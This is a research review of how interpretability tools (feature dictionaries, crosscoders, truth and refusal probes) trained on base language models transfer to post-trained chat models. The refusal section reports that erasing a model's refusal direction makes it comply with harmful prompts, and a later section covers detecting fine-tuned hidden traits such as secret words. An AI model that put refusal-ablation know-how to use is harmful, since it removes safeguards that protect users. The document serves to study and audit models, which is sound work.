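Kissane and colleagues also tested Mistral on about 50 instructions and its generated answers. The base dictionary explained 49.7% of the variance on the answers, against 54.4% for the chat dictionary. This small gap is weak evidence that the models are similar, because both dictionaries were trained only on the Pile. Even splicing in the chat dictionary raised the chat model's loss on its answers from 0.16 to 0.46. Both dictionaries could easily lack a feature that fires only in conversations, and comparing them would not reveal it.

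Kissane and colleagues adapted the base Mistral dictionary to the chat model by continuing to train it on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, against 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. With all tokens included, the adapted dictionary explained 65.4% of the variance and gave a loss of 1.81, compared with 69.4% and 1.78 for the one trained from scratch. But the latter used more features per token (101 against 86), which makes reconstruction easier. The two were therefore roughly equal in quality, though the adaptation used under 1% as much training data. Nobody checked whether the adapted features were as easy to interpret.

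Kissane and colleagues took the transfer as a sign that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. Later dictionary studies have questioned that inference, and Galichin and colleagues propose feature drift as the explanation instead.

### The failure on Gemma

The Gemma results in the table are different, because the dictionaries transferred badly in both directions. When the base dictionary was applied to the chat model, the explained variance was −1,499%, which means the squared error of the reconstruction was about sixteen times the variance in the activations. The chat dictionary did even worse on the base model. It activated 6,928 features per token, compared with 39 for the base dictionary, and the loss rose from 2.11 to 98.30. Deleting the layer's activations entirely would have given a loss of 12.45.

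Each dictionary worked well on the model it came from, so poor dictionaries don't explain the failure. Kissane and colleagues point to the Gemma chat model's weights, which differ from its base model's by more than is usual for fine-tuned models. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one model and leaves open why the weights moved so far. The paper treats Gemma as an exception, though it covers only three model families, too few to show that Gemma is unusual.

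In a follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024), Mencattini, Florea and Kutsyk applied existing base dictionaries to a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and to the Gemma chat model fine-tuned further on Python code. They also measured how similar the activations were.

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, chat and then Python |
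|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity with the base model's activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, base model | 68% | 97% |
| Variance explained, fine-tuned model | 58% | −1,027% |
| Loss added by the dictionary, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss added by the dictionary, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Mean correlation of a feature's strength across the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

For the last row, Mencattini and colleagues sampled about 1,000 features per model and correlated how strongly each one fired on the same tokens in both models. Around 10% of the Gemma features still had a correlation above 0.8, so a few may have kept their meaning although the dictionary as a whole had become useless. The low average doesn't prove that the other features disappeared, because a frozen dictionary measures each feature along its old direction, and a feature that had only changed direction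 would look the same as one that was gone.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter who had worked at Google conjectured that Google might have distilled the small Gemma models from larger ones, using different larger models for the base and Python versions. A reply pointed out that the Python model is a fine-tune of the released chat model, and that dictionaries had already failed on the chat model. The base and chat models could still have been distilled from different models.

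Google's report, *Gemma* (2024), doesn't settle the matter. It describes supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of human-written and synthetic examples, then reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human preferences, which was ordinary for the time. It mentions no distillation step, but the synthetic examples could have come from a larger model, since the report doesn't identify the model that produced them. It also doesn't give the number of examples.

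The failure on Gemma matters a great deal if distillation caused it, because developers now distil far more than they did then. It is worrying even if distillation was not the cause, because nothing in the published recipe would have led anyone to expect that tools would transfer to Mistral and Qwen but break on Gemma. The cosine similarity of the activations did separate the case where the tools transferred from the case where they broke, and it takes little compute, but two cases are too few to establish it as a reliable test.

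### Knowledge and truth

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared where base and post-trained models store facts and how they represent truth, refusal and confidence, without using dictionaries. The main comparisons paired Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with their developers' own chat versions. The paper also included versions of both base models that other groups had trained with SFT alone.

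To locate a fact in a model, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They recorded the activations on the true statement, then ran the false one with a single activation, at one layer and one token, replaced by its counterpart from the true statement. If the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location affected the answer. They repeated this for every layer and token to map which locations mattered. The maps of the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven Llama datasets, and the Mistral results were similar.

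The correlations probably exaggerate the agreement somewhat. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest. Most of each map is then zero, so two maps that share a few high values at the city, the country and the last token will correlate strongly even if they differ in finer detail.

Exchanging activations between models revealed more. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones. However, Prakash and colleagues had successfully moved activations from fine-tuned models into a base model. The results may differ because Prakash and colleagues replaced only the output of a few attention heads and left the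 rest of LLaMA's residual stream unchanged, while Du and colleagues overwrote the whole activation at a position, including anything that post-training had added.

Truth transferred best. Du and colleagues averaged the activations on true statements, subtracted the average on false ones, and used the resulting direction as a linear probe:

$$t = \mathrm{mean}\big(h(s) : s \text{ true}\big) - \mathrm{mean}\big(h(s) : s \text{ false}\big)$$

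They trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth, in rotation. On the Llama chat model, the base model's probe was at worst 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the chat model's own, and it was more accurate on three of the six sets. In steering tests, adding or subtracting the base model's direction flipped the chat model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as effectively as the chat model's own direction did.

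The statements are short and unambiguous, mostly about topics such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. These facts appear many times in any model's pretraining data, and post-training is unlikely to change how the model represents them. We can't tell from these data whether the direction would also transfer to a chat model's false claims about its own work.

### Refusal and confidence

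Refusal gave the opposite result. For each model, Du and colleagues computed a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then erased it from the model while it answered harmful prompts, or added it while it answered harmless ones, and counted answers that opened with a phrase like "I can't". These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after erasing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
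|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect, and the result was similar for Gemma 2 9B. Du and colleagues also count Qwen 1.5 0.5B as a failure, but their figures are more mixed. Erasing the base model's direction cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by erasing the chat model's own direction.

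The base model's weak tendency to refuse could explain some of this. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, and erasing its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%. A direction computed from a model that rarely refuses may mostly reflect the topics of harmful prompts. Du and colleagues also chose the best token position separately for each model, so the low cosine similarity they report between the refusal directions is partly a comparison of different places in the prompt.

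*Base LLMs refuse too*, by Kissane and colleagues, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. A direction taken from a chat model could also switch refusal on or off in its base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seemed to strengthen a mechanism that was already there.

The two findings are compatible. A base model's later layers may already produce a refusal when activations move far enough along a certain direction, while harmful prompts do not yet move them that far. Post-training would then mainly make harmful prompts trigger this existing response. In that case, researchers who look for the refusal direction in the base model's activations on those prompts would find the wrong one, although the right one exists in the model.

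LLaMA 1 7B was an exception, because chat training seemed to do more than reinforce what the model had learned in pretraining. Its training data predates ChatGPT, whereas the data for newer base models may include many pages of chatbots declining requests. Chat transcripts in the pretraining data could therefore explain some of the apparent stability, much as mid-training could in later models.

Post-trained models assign different probabilities to their answers than base models do, and are often overconfident. A plausible cause was a change in the entropy neurons in the last layer, which make the distribution over next tokens sharper or flatter without changing which token is most likely. Du and colleagues picked the ten clearest examples of these neurons in each model. Eight to ten of them were the same before and after post-training, with nearly identical weights, which suggests that something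 else accounts for the change in confidence. However, they selected the neurons by their weights alone, so they would have missed any change in how strongly the same neurons fire.

Post-training may need to change little inside a model to alter its behavior. In earlier work that Du and colleagues cite, Lee and colleagues used DPO to make a model less toxic. The parts that promote toxic text remained in place, but the model learned to bypass them through small offsets spread over many components. Checking only whether the old parts were still present would have missed this change.

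### The same idea about behaviour

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a related claim about what models can do. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 with LIMA, a model they fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that further training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) groups the supporting evidence by method. Researchers have got good behaviour by training on few examples, by updating few parameters, or, as Lin and colleagues did with URIAL, by using a well-designed prompt and no training. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that the hypothesis holds for style but not for skill. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base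 models on up to 10,000 examples per task. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while accuracy in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept rising as a power of the number of examples. They also showed how earlier evaluations could miss this. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematical ones, yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers on 84.4% of the problems. None of this work measured activations. A model could gain a skill by using existing features better, as Goat did with LLaMA's circuit, and learning a new style could change its activations a great deal.

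### What the studies never varied

All the models in these comparisons of internals were existing releases, except FLoat-7B, which Prakash and colleagues trained themselves. Using existing models saved money and kept the comparisons realistic, but it left untested several things that have since changed the most.

- **Amount of post-training.** Nobody trained one base model for longer and longer and watched a tool degrade. Du and colleagues did compare SFT versions with full chat versions, but different groups had trained them on different data, so the comparison says nothing about quantity.
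- **Distillation.** No study compared two models that differed only in whether a stronger model had written the training answers. The Gemma conjecture therefore remained untested.
- **Long reinforcement learning.** Vicuna had none, and Gemma's was the kind that optimizes for human preferences. None of the models had gone through a long run of RLVR.
- **Scale.** The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and the dictionary studies looked at a single layer in each.

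Mencattini and colleagues acknowledged the first of these gaps and suggested a controlled setup for relating fine-tuning compute to how well a dictionary transfers.

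## Feature dictionaries on later model pairs

The dictionary tests described so far used chat models from 2023 and early 2024. Later tests cover Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, whose developers reported heavier post-training. Meta put Llama 3.1 through six rounds of SFT and DPO. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on over a million SFT examples, then used DPO and reinforcement learning. Google trained the Gemma 2 chat models largely on a bigger model's answers. None of the three had a long run of RLVR, so their post-training falls between that of the early chat models and that of today's.

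On these pairs, a dictionary trained on the base model still reconstructs the chat model's activations fairly well, but often with different features. A good reconstruction is weak evidence that post-training added nothing new.

### Gemma 2 9B

Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, nearly all trained on base models. To check whether these would also work on a chat model, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) trained extra SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at three of its 42 layers. They had the chat model answer 1,024 prompts, then replaced its activations on those answers with reconstructions from either the base SAEs or the chat SAEs.

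The base dictionaries raised the model's loss almost as little as the chat dictionaries did, but the gap in unexplained variance was wider. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights existing features and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. That would explain why the two measures disagree, as they did on Qwen 1.5 in the earlier tests.

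Lieberum and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that chat activations are base activations at a different size. They rescaled the chat activations to the average length of the base model's, and the base dictionaries did very slightly worse.

The test has two weaknesses. The loss is averaged over whole answers, so a feature that matters only for the first few words, such as one that decides whether the model refuses, would barely affect it. The chat dictionaries are also a poor comparison, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on web documents placed between chat markers. Dictionaries trained on real conversations would probably have reconstructed the answers better, widening the gap.

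The base dictionaries transferred to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B even though Google distilled the model from a larger one during both pretraining and post-training. One commenter attributed the failure of dictionaries on Gemma v1 to distillation, but the Gemma 2 result shows that distillation doesn't always prevent transfer. It might do so when the base and chat models learn from different teachers.

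### Dictionaries for Gemma 3 and Qwen3

Gemma 3's post-training is closer to current practice. Google distilled the chat models from a larger model and then used reinforcement learning, with rewards that included correct answers to mathematics problems. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for both the base and chat versions, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They made the chat dictionaries by continuing to train the base dictionaries on answers that the chat models had written. They cite earlier DeepMind results indicating that this further training usually doesn't require replacing a large fraction of the features.

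McDougall and colleagues' choice to start the chat dictionaries from base features suggests that those features are a good starting point on Gemma 3 too, although it doesn't measure how well they transfer. They evidently thought separate chat dictionaries were worth training. But a dictionary that starts from the base features tends to stay near them, even where one trained from scratch would have learned something else, so a close match between the two dictionaries is weaker evidence that the models are similar than it seems.

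Alibaba's Qwen team relied more heavily on base models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but for six of the seven it offers only base-model dictionaries. All the dictionaries were trained on pretraining data. The team proposes using such dictionaries during post-training, for example to stop a model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer. That works only if features keep roughly the same meaning as training changes the weights.

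*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced dictionaries for the Qwen3 chat models rather than base models, on the grounds that chat models are closer to what people deploy. These dictionaries were trained on educational web pages, so they too could lack features that fire only in conversations.

### Six pairs, one change at a time

Galichin and colleagues separated the effects of the model and the text. They used six model pairs: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each base model, they trained dictionaries on SlimPajama, a large pretraining corpus, at three layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the model. They then changed the test text to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and finally also replaced the base model with its post-trained version.

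| Dictionary from | Tested on | Test text | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | Pretraining text | Starting point |
| Base model | Base model | Conversations | About 5 points higher |
| Base model | Chat model | Conversations | A further 2 to 3 points higher |
| Chat model | Chat model | Conversations | About 9 points lower than the row above |

The same dictionary scored only 2 to 3 percentage points lower on the chat model than on the base model when both processed the same text. In the earlier tests, the drop on Mistral was about 7 points. Those tests used different text and dictionaries, so the smaller drop here doesn't show that heavier post-training changes a model less. But the comparison gives no sign that transfer got worse with heavier post-training.

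The 9-point gap in the last row is harder to interpret because the chat dictionary's training data matched the test data in both model and type of text. Separating the two effects would require another dictionary, trained on the base model's activations on conversations. Without one, post-training could account for anywhere from a couple of points to nearly all nine.

Qwen2.5 was an exception, with almost no deterioration in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. That could explain why switching to the chat model made little difference, but it doesn't obviously explain why switching to conversations didn't either, since the dictionary was trained only on SlimPajama.

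Very large activations may partly explain why dictionaries transfer well on Qwen2.5. In some models a few tokens, often the first in a text, have activations many times larger than the rest. Those tokens then account for much of the total variance, so a dictionary that reconstructs them well gets a good score even if it reconstructs the other tokens poorly. The Qwen team removed such activations when it trained its own dictionaries. Galichin and colleagues excluded only the markers for the start and end of a text, and Qwen2.5 normally runs without a start marker, so the first token may have stayed in. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports unexplained variance both in total and as a "content" figure meant to exclude this distortion. For one Gemma 2 2B dictionary the two were close, at 22.6% and 23.8%. The same check on Qwen2.5 would show whether very large activations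 inflated its transfer score.

### Feature drift

Earlier work explained the transfer by the similarity of the activations. That explanation cannot hold for the 13% to 17% of tokens where Galichin and colleagues found a cosine similarity below 0.9.

For these divergent tokens they computed what they call the explained ratio:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{chat} - x_{base} \rVert^2}$$

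The ratio divides the error of the base dictionary's reconstruction by the error from using the base model's activation as a guess at the chat model's. It was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary captured some of what chat training had changed.

It did so with different features. The intersection ratios of 0.1 to 0.5 reported earlier mean that the two models shared between 18 and 67 of the 100 features active in each on a token. Galichin and colleagues conclude from this feature drift that models do not learn new concepts during fine-tuning.

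Selecting tokens whose activations diverged almost guarantees an explained ratio below 1, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. When two activations have the same length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length. A dictionary of ordinary quality, which misses 10% of the squared length, then scores 0.5, and it scores even lower on tokens that diverged further. Galichin and colleagues don't report feature overlap for tokens whose activations hardly changed, so the overlap has no baseline. They also measured both quantities on pretraining text, where the chat model has no user to answer.

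The results from Galichin and colleagues support the claim about coverage but count against the claim that the same features fire in the same contexts, at least on the divergent tokens. The claim about similar activations holds for roughly five tokens in six. They did not measure how far the weights moved or whether later layers use the features as before.

Base-dictionary features only partly reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. On Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful prompts in the chat model, and found the combination closest to that direction. The cosine was 0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unaccounted for. When they instead chose the features by their activity in the base model, the cosine was only 0.34.

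### Small movements that switch many features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports how much active features change in Gemma 3 1B when the activations themselves barely move. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version on four narrow tasks, updating all the weights, and tracked the changes with a frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionary made for the original chat model. The table shows the cosine similarity between the activations before and after training, and between the two lists of feature strengths, at layer 22 of 26.

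| Task | Training examples | Cosine of activations | Cosine of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The features changed less in earlier layers. At layer 7 the cosine of the feature strengths stayed between 0.87 and 0.95.

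Chopra also recorded how the measures changed with more training, which none of the early comparisons did. On the first task, the cosine of the activations fell from 0.971 after 400 examples to 0.960 after 2,000, while the cosine of the feature strengths fell from 0.740 to 0.557 and was still falling when training stopped. Someone looking only at the activations would have concluded that the model had almost stopped changing.

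Part of the contrast comes from the measures. When two activations of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one. The dictionary also sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small change in the activations can switch a weak feature on or off. The natural comparison would be a random disturbance of the same length. If that lowered the cosine of the feature strengths just as much, the drop would reflect how fragile dictionaries are and would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

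Extending Chopra's curve to full post-training would be a mistake. OLMo 3's SFT uses about a thousand times as many examples, but it also differs in covering a broad mixture of tasks and starting from a base model.

### Searching for new features with crosscoders

A base dictionary cannot contain a feature that exists only in the chat model, but a crosscoder can. From its single list of feature strengths $f_j$, it rebuilds the two models' activations as follows:

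$$\hat{x}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{x}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

Researchers then compare the lengths of a feature's two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

A score near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A score of 1 means the base model's vector has zero length, and early crosscoder studies interpreted such features as products of chat training.

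Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested that reading in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and conversations. The crosscoder found 3,176 features that counted as chat-only by the usual criterion, a score above 0.9, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

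The fault lies in the term that keeps the dictionary sparse. The original method adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{base} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert\big)$$

One consequence is the shrinkage described earlier, in which the penalty pushes a weak but real base vector to zero. The other is that the crosscoder can split one shared concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1, and the concept is present at strength 1. One shared feature incurs a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one with a vector only in the base model and one with a vector only in the chat model, incur the same total penalty, 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the split, and the chat-only feature then looks like something chat training created. Minder and colleagues found such pairs,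 with the two vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

To detect false positives, they took each supposedly new feature and calculated how large a multiple of it best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - x_i^{base} \big\rVert^2$$

They did the same for the chat model and divided the first number by the second. A result near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a result near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They could tell the two faults apart by fitting the feature to different parts of the base activation. If the penalty had shrunk the base vector away, traces of the feature should appear in the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. If the crosscoder had split the concept, the traces should appear in the part that it rebuilt.

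To remedy this, they dropped the penalty and used a version of the crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. A concept split into two features takes up two of these limited places, while a shared one takes up only one, so training favours sharing. This version classed far fewer features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of those passed the test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

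Most of the features that remained specific to chat are easy to recognise. Some fire on requests for harmful instructions, and another on remarks that stereotype a group of people. Others fire when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or says how long the answer should be. An assistant has to track these things, which are seldom needed to predict web text.

To see whether the features matter, Minder and colleagues added the contribution of selected chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they tested in each answer, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%.

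Where these features fire matters for every study discussed so far. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In another hybrid, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on those markers and the base model's everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better. Galichin and colleagues measured drift on ordinary pretraining text, which has no such markers, so their measurements left out a place where much of the change seems to be.

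The gap between base and chat predictions was also more than three times as large over those early tokens as over the full answer. This supports the doubt about the Gemma 2 9B test, because averaging over long answers gives little weight to the tokens where the two models differ most.

These results don't refute feature drift. A feature that exists in both models but fires in new contexts after chat training could also look specific to the chat model, and Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish this case from a new feature. The refusal features on their list may be directions from the base model that chat training put to a new use, as Galichin and colleagues believe. Both groups studied Gemma 2 2B, and their findings are compatible.

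### Why good reconstruction can hide new features

A feature dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss important new features, because unexplained variance is averaged over all tokens and those features can be rare. This weakens the argument that post-training adds no new features, which relies on good reconstruction.

Suppose chat training creates a feature that fires on one token in a thousand and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens. It would account for 0.01% of the total variance, so a base dictionary could miss a hundred such features and its unexplained variance would rise by just one percentage point. In Galichin and colleagues' results, switching from the base model to the chat model raised unexplained variance by 2 to 3 points, which could include hundreds of missed features. A decision to refuse could easily be this rare, because the model makes it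 once per request, near the end of the prompt. Loss has the same weakness because it is also averaged over every token.

A crosscoder rebuilds part of each activation and misses the rest, and experiments by Minder and colleagues provide direct evidence that the missed part matters. When they gave the hybrid everything the crosscoder had learned about the chat model, they closed 59% of the gap over full answers. When they kept the base model's features and swapped in only the missed part of the chat activation, they closed slightly more. Over full answers, the missed part therefore contained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the features did. The features were clearly better only in the first few tokens. This crosscoder was also trained on the chat model, an advantage that a dictionary transferred from the base model doesn't have.

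*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ten models fine-tuned to acquire one known, narrow trait, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model hints at but never reveals. Standard crosscoders did poorly at finding the features responsible for the trait. Only a limited number of features can be active at a time, and frequently used features shared by both models reduce the crosscoder's error more than a rare new one does, so they fill the available slots.

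Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and required those features alone to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$L_\Delta = \big\lVert (x^{tuned} - x^{base}) - (W^{tuned} - W^{base})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and the two matrices $W$ hold their direction vectors in each model. The new crosscoder found features that, when added or subtracted, strengthened or weakened the trained trait. Its explained variance was typically within 1 to 2 points of the standard crosscoder's. Two dictionaries can therefore have almost the same explained variance even when only one contains the features that drive the behaviour.

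These ten models are an extreme case, since each had a single added trait and most started as finished chat models. Ordinary post-training changes many common behaviours at once, and those changes are easier to find. But it may well also add narrow behaviours, such as a rule about one dangerous topic, and a safety team would care about those in particular.

Features that differ between a base dictionary and a chat dictionary also don't prove that the models differ, because training a dictionary twice on the same model can give different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point with dictionaries that perform alike but contain different features. On Qwen3-8B, a dictionary with a training budget of 5 million recovered 98.4% of the loss that deleting the layer would cause, and one with a budget of 500 million recovered 98.9%. These scores don't show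 whether the two dictionaries learned the same concepts. A study that compares base and chat dictionaries feature by feature therefore needs a control that compares two dictionaries trained on the same model.

Intervening on the base model would better separate new features from old ones. As part of their procedure, Kassem and colleagues add the direction they found to the base model's activations and look for the trained behaviour. If it appears, the base model could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning mainly taught the model when to use it. If it doesn't, either the direction or the later computation that uses it is probably new.

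## Models released with a checkpoint after every stage

The comparisons so far used only a base model and its finished chat version, so they could measure how much a model changed but not when. A few developers also release stage checkpoints, the weights saved at the end of each post-training stage. Researchers can run the same test on every checkpoint and see at which stage the result changes. Of the public evidence, these tests come closest to measuring how the change inside a model relates to the amount of post-training.

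Four studies from 2026 compared the checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. In most of their tests, the largest change came during SFT, and the later stages added little. Post-training also tended to change how a model turns information into an answer more than it changed the information itself, though this second pattern has important exceptions.

### What the stages can and cannot separate

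SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning use different data and objectives, and each starts from the model the previous stage produced, so successive checkpoints don't represent increasing amounts of the same training. The amount of training also differs between stages, and in Apertus 1.5 nearly all the weight updates come from SFT. If a measurement levels off after SFT, preference training may not affect it, or there may have been too little preference training to change it.

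SFT also comes first in nearly every released series, so these series can't show whether SFT changes the model most because of the training itself or because it comes first. OLMo 3's RL-Zero line could separate these explanations, because the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The order of the later stages differs between Apertus 1.5 and the OLMo models. But developers release only one run of each stage, so it is unclear how much two checkpoints would differ by chance.

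### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock ran the most detailed of the four studies, on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Three of the six have stage checkpoints: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The first task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. The prompt contains all the evidence needed, so a model can't fail because it never learned some fact.

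Laubrock scored each answer by the model's preference between the two possible words, whichever one it would have output:

$$s = \log P(\text{AI}) - \log P(\text{human}), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

The AUC treats AI texts as the positive class, and $z$ converts it into standard deviations on a normal curve. Chance is $d' = 0$, and $d' = 1$ corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. A negative value means the model scores human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards "human" can't produce a negative value, because it shifts $s$ equally for all texts.

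Probes separated the two classes well in every model, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the probes were picking up ordinary stylistic cues. The models made little use of those cues in their own answers. With a plain prompt, the answers had a $d'$ between −1.01 and +1.64, and many were below chance.

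Post-training made the answers worse. $d'$ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons that used the same prompt before and after post-training. The average change in $d'$ across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11), roughly equivalent to an AUC falling from 0.60 to 0.50. In models with checkpoints between stages, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Model and texts | Base | After SFT | Final model |
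|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5, summaries | +0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 2, newspaper | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| OLMo 3 Think, newspaper | +0.60 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Apertus 1.5, chats | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2, chats | −0.07 | +0.38 | +0.28 |

In these six cases, the later stages together changed the score by at most 0.10. The clearest exception is OLMo 3's Instruct line, whose score on the chats was still −0.09 after SFT and fell to −0.30 after DPO.

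The average decline (−0.29 across three wordings of the prompt) is more reliable than any single row, because only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings. The decline would also be hard to notice in use. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, and only the strength of its preference varied.

A wrong idea of what AI text looks like could explain part of the failure, so Laubrock put labelled examples in the prompt. With sixteen examples, most models did better, both base and post-trained, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

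Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. If the prompt says that 80% of the texts come from an AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge raises $s$ for every text by $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. The base models raised $s$ by 0.06 to 0.51 times that amount, and five of the six post-trained models by 1.3 to 3.9 times. Part of the difference arises because post-trained models give more extreme preferences about everything.

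### Repairing negation

Judgments of negated statements changed in the opposite direction. Probes reached the highest $d'$ measurable here, 4.54, in all six base models.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 |
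| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |

The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly, presumably because their pretraining included instruction-like text. We would expect this if mid-training now teaches some of what post-training used to. Post-training changed the answers much less for statements about assorted facts without negation. The base models were already using most of the information the probes could find, so there was little for post-training to improve.

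SFT changed what the general truth direction represents, but the perfect scores of probes trained directly on negated statements could not show this. Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones from the same checkpoint. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements as truer than true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43), because its direction reflected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same procedure gave $d'$ values of +0.69 and +3.05. Safety probes resemble the probe trained on plain statements, since developers train them on some examples and use them on others.

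### Which layers and which tokens changed

Probes show that information is available, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock therefore built hybrids of a base model and its SFT version, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. This technique, called model stitching, works here without an adapter because both models started from the same weights.

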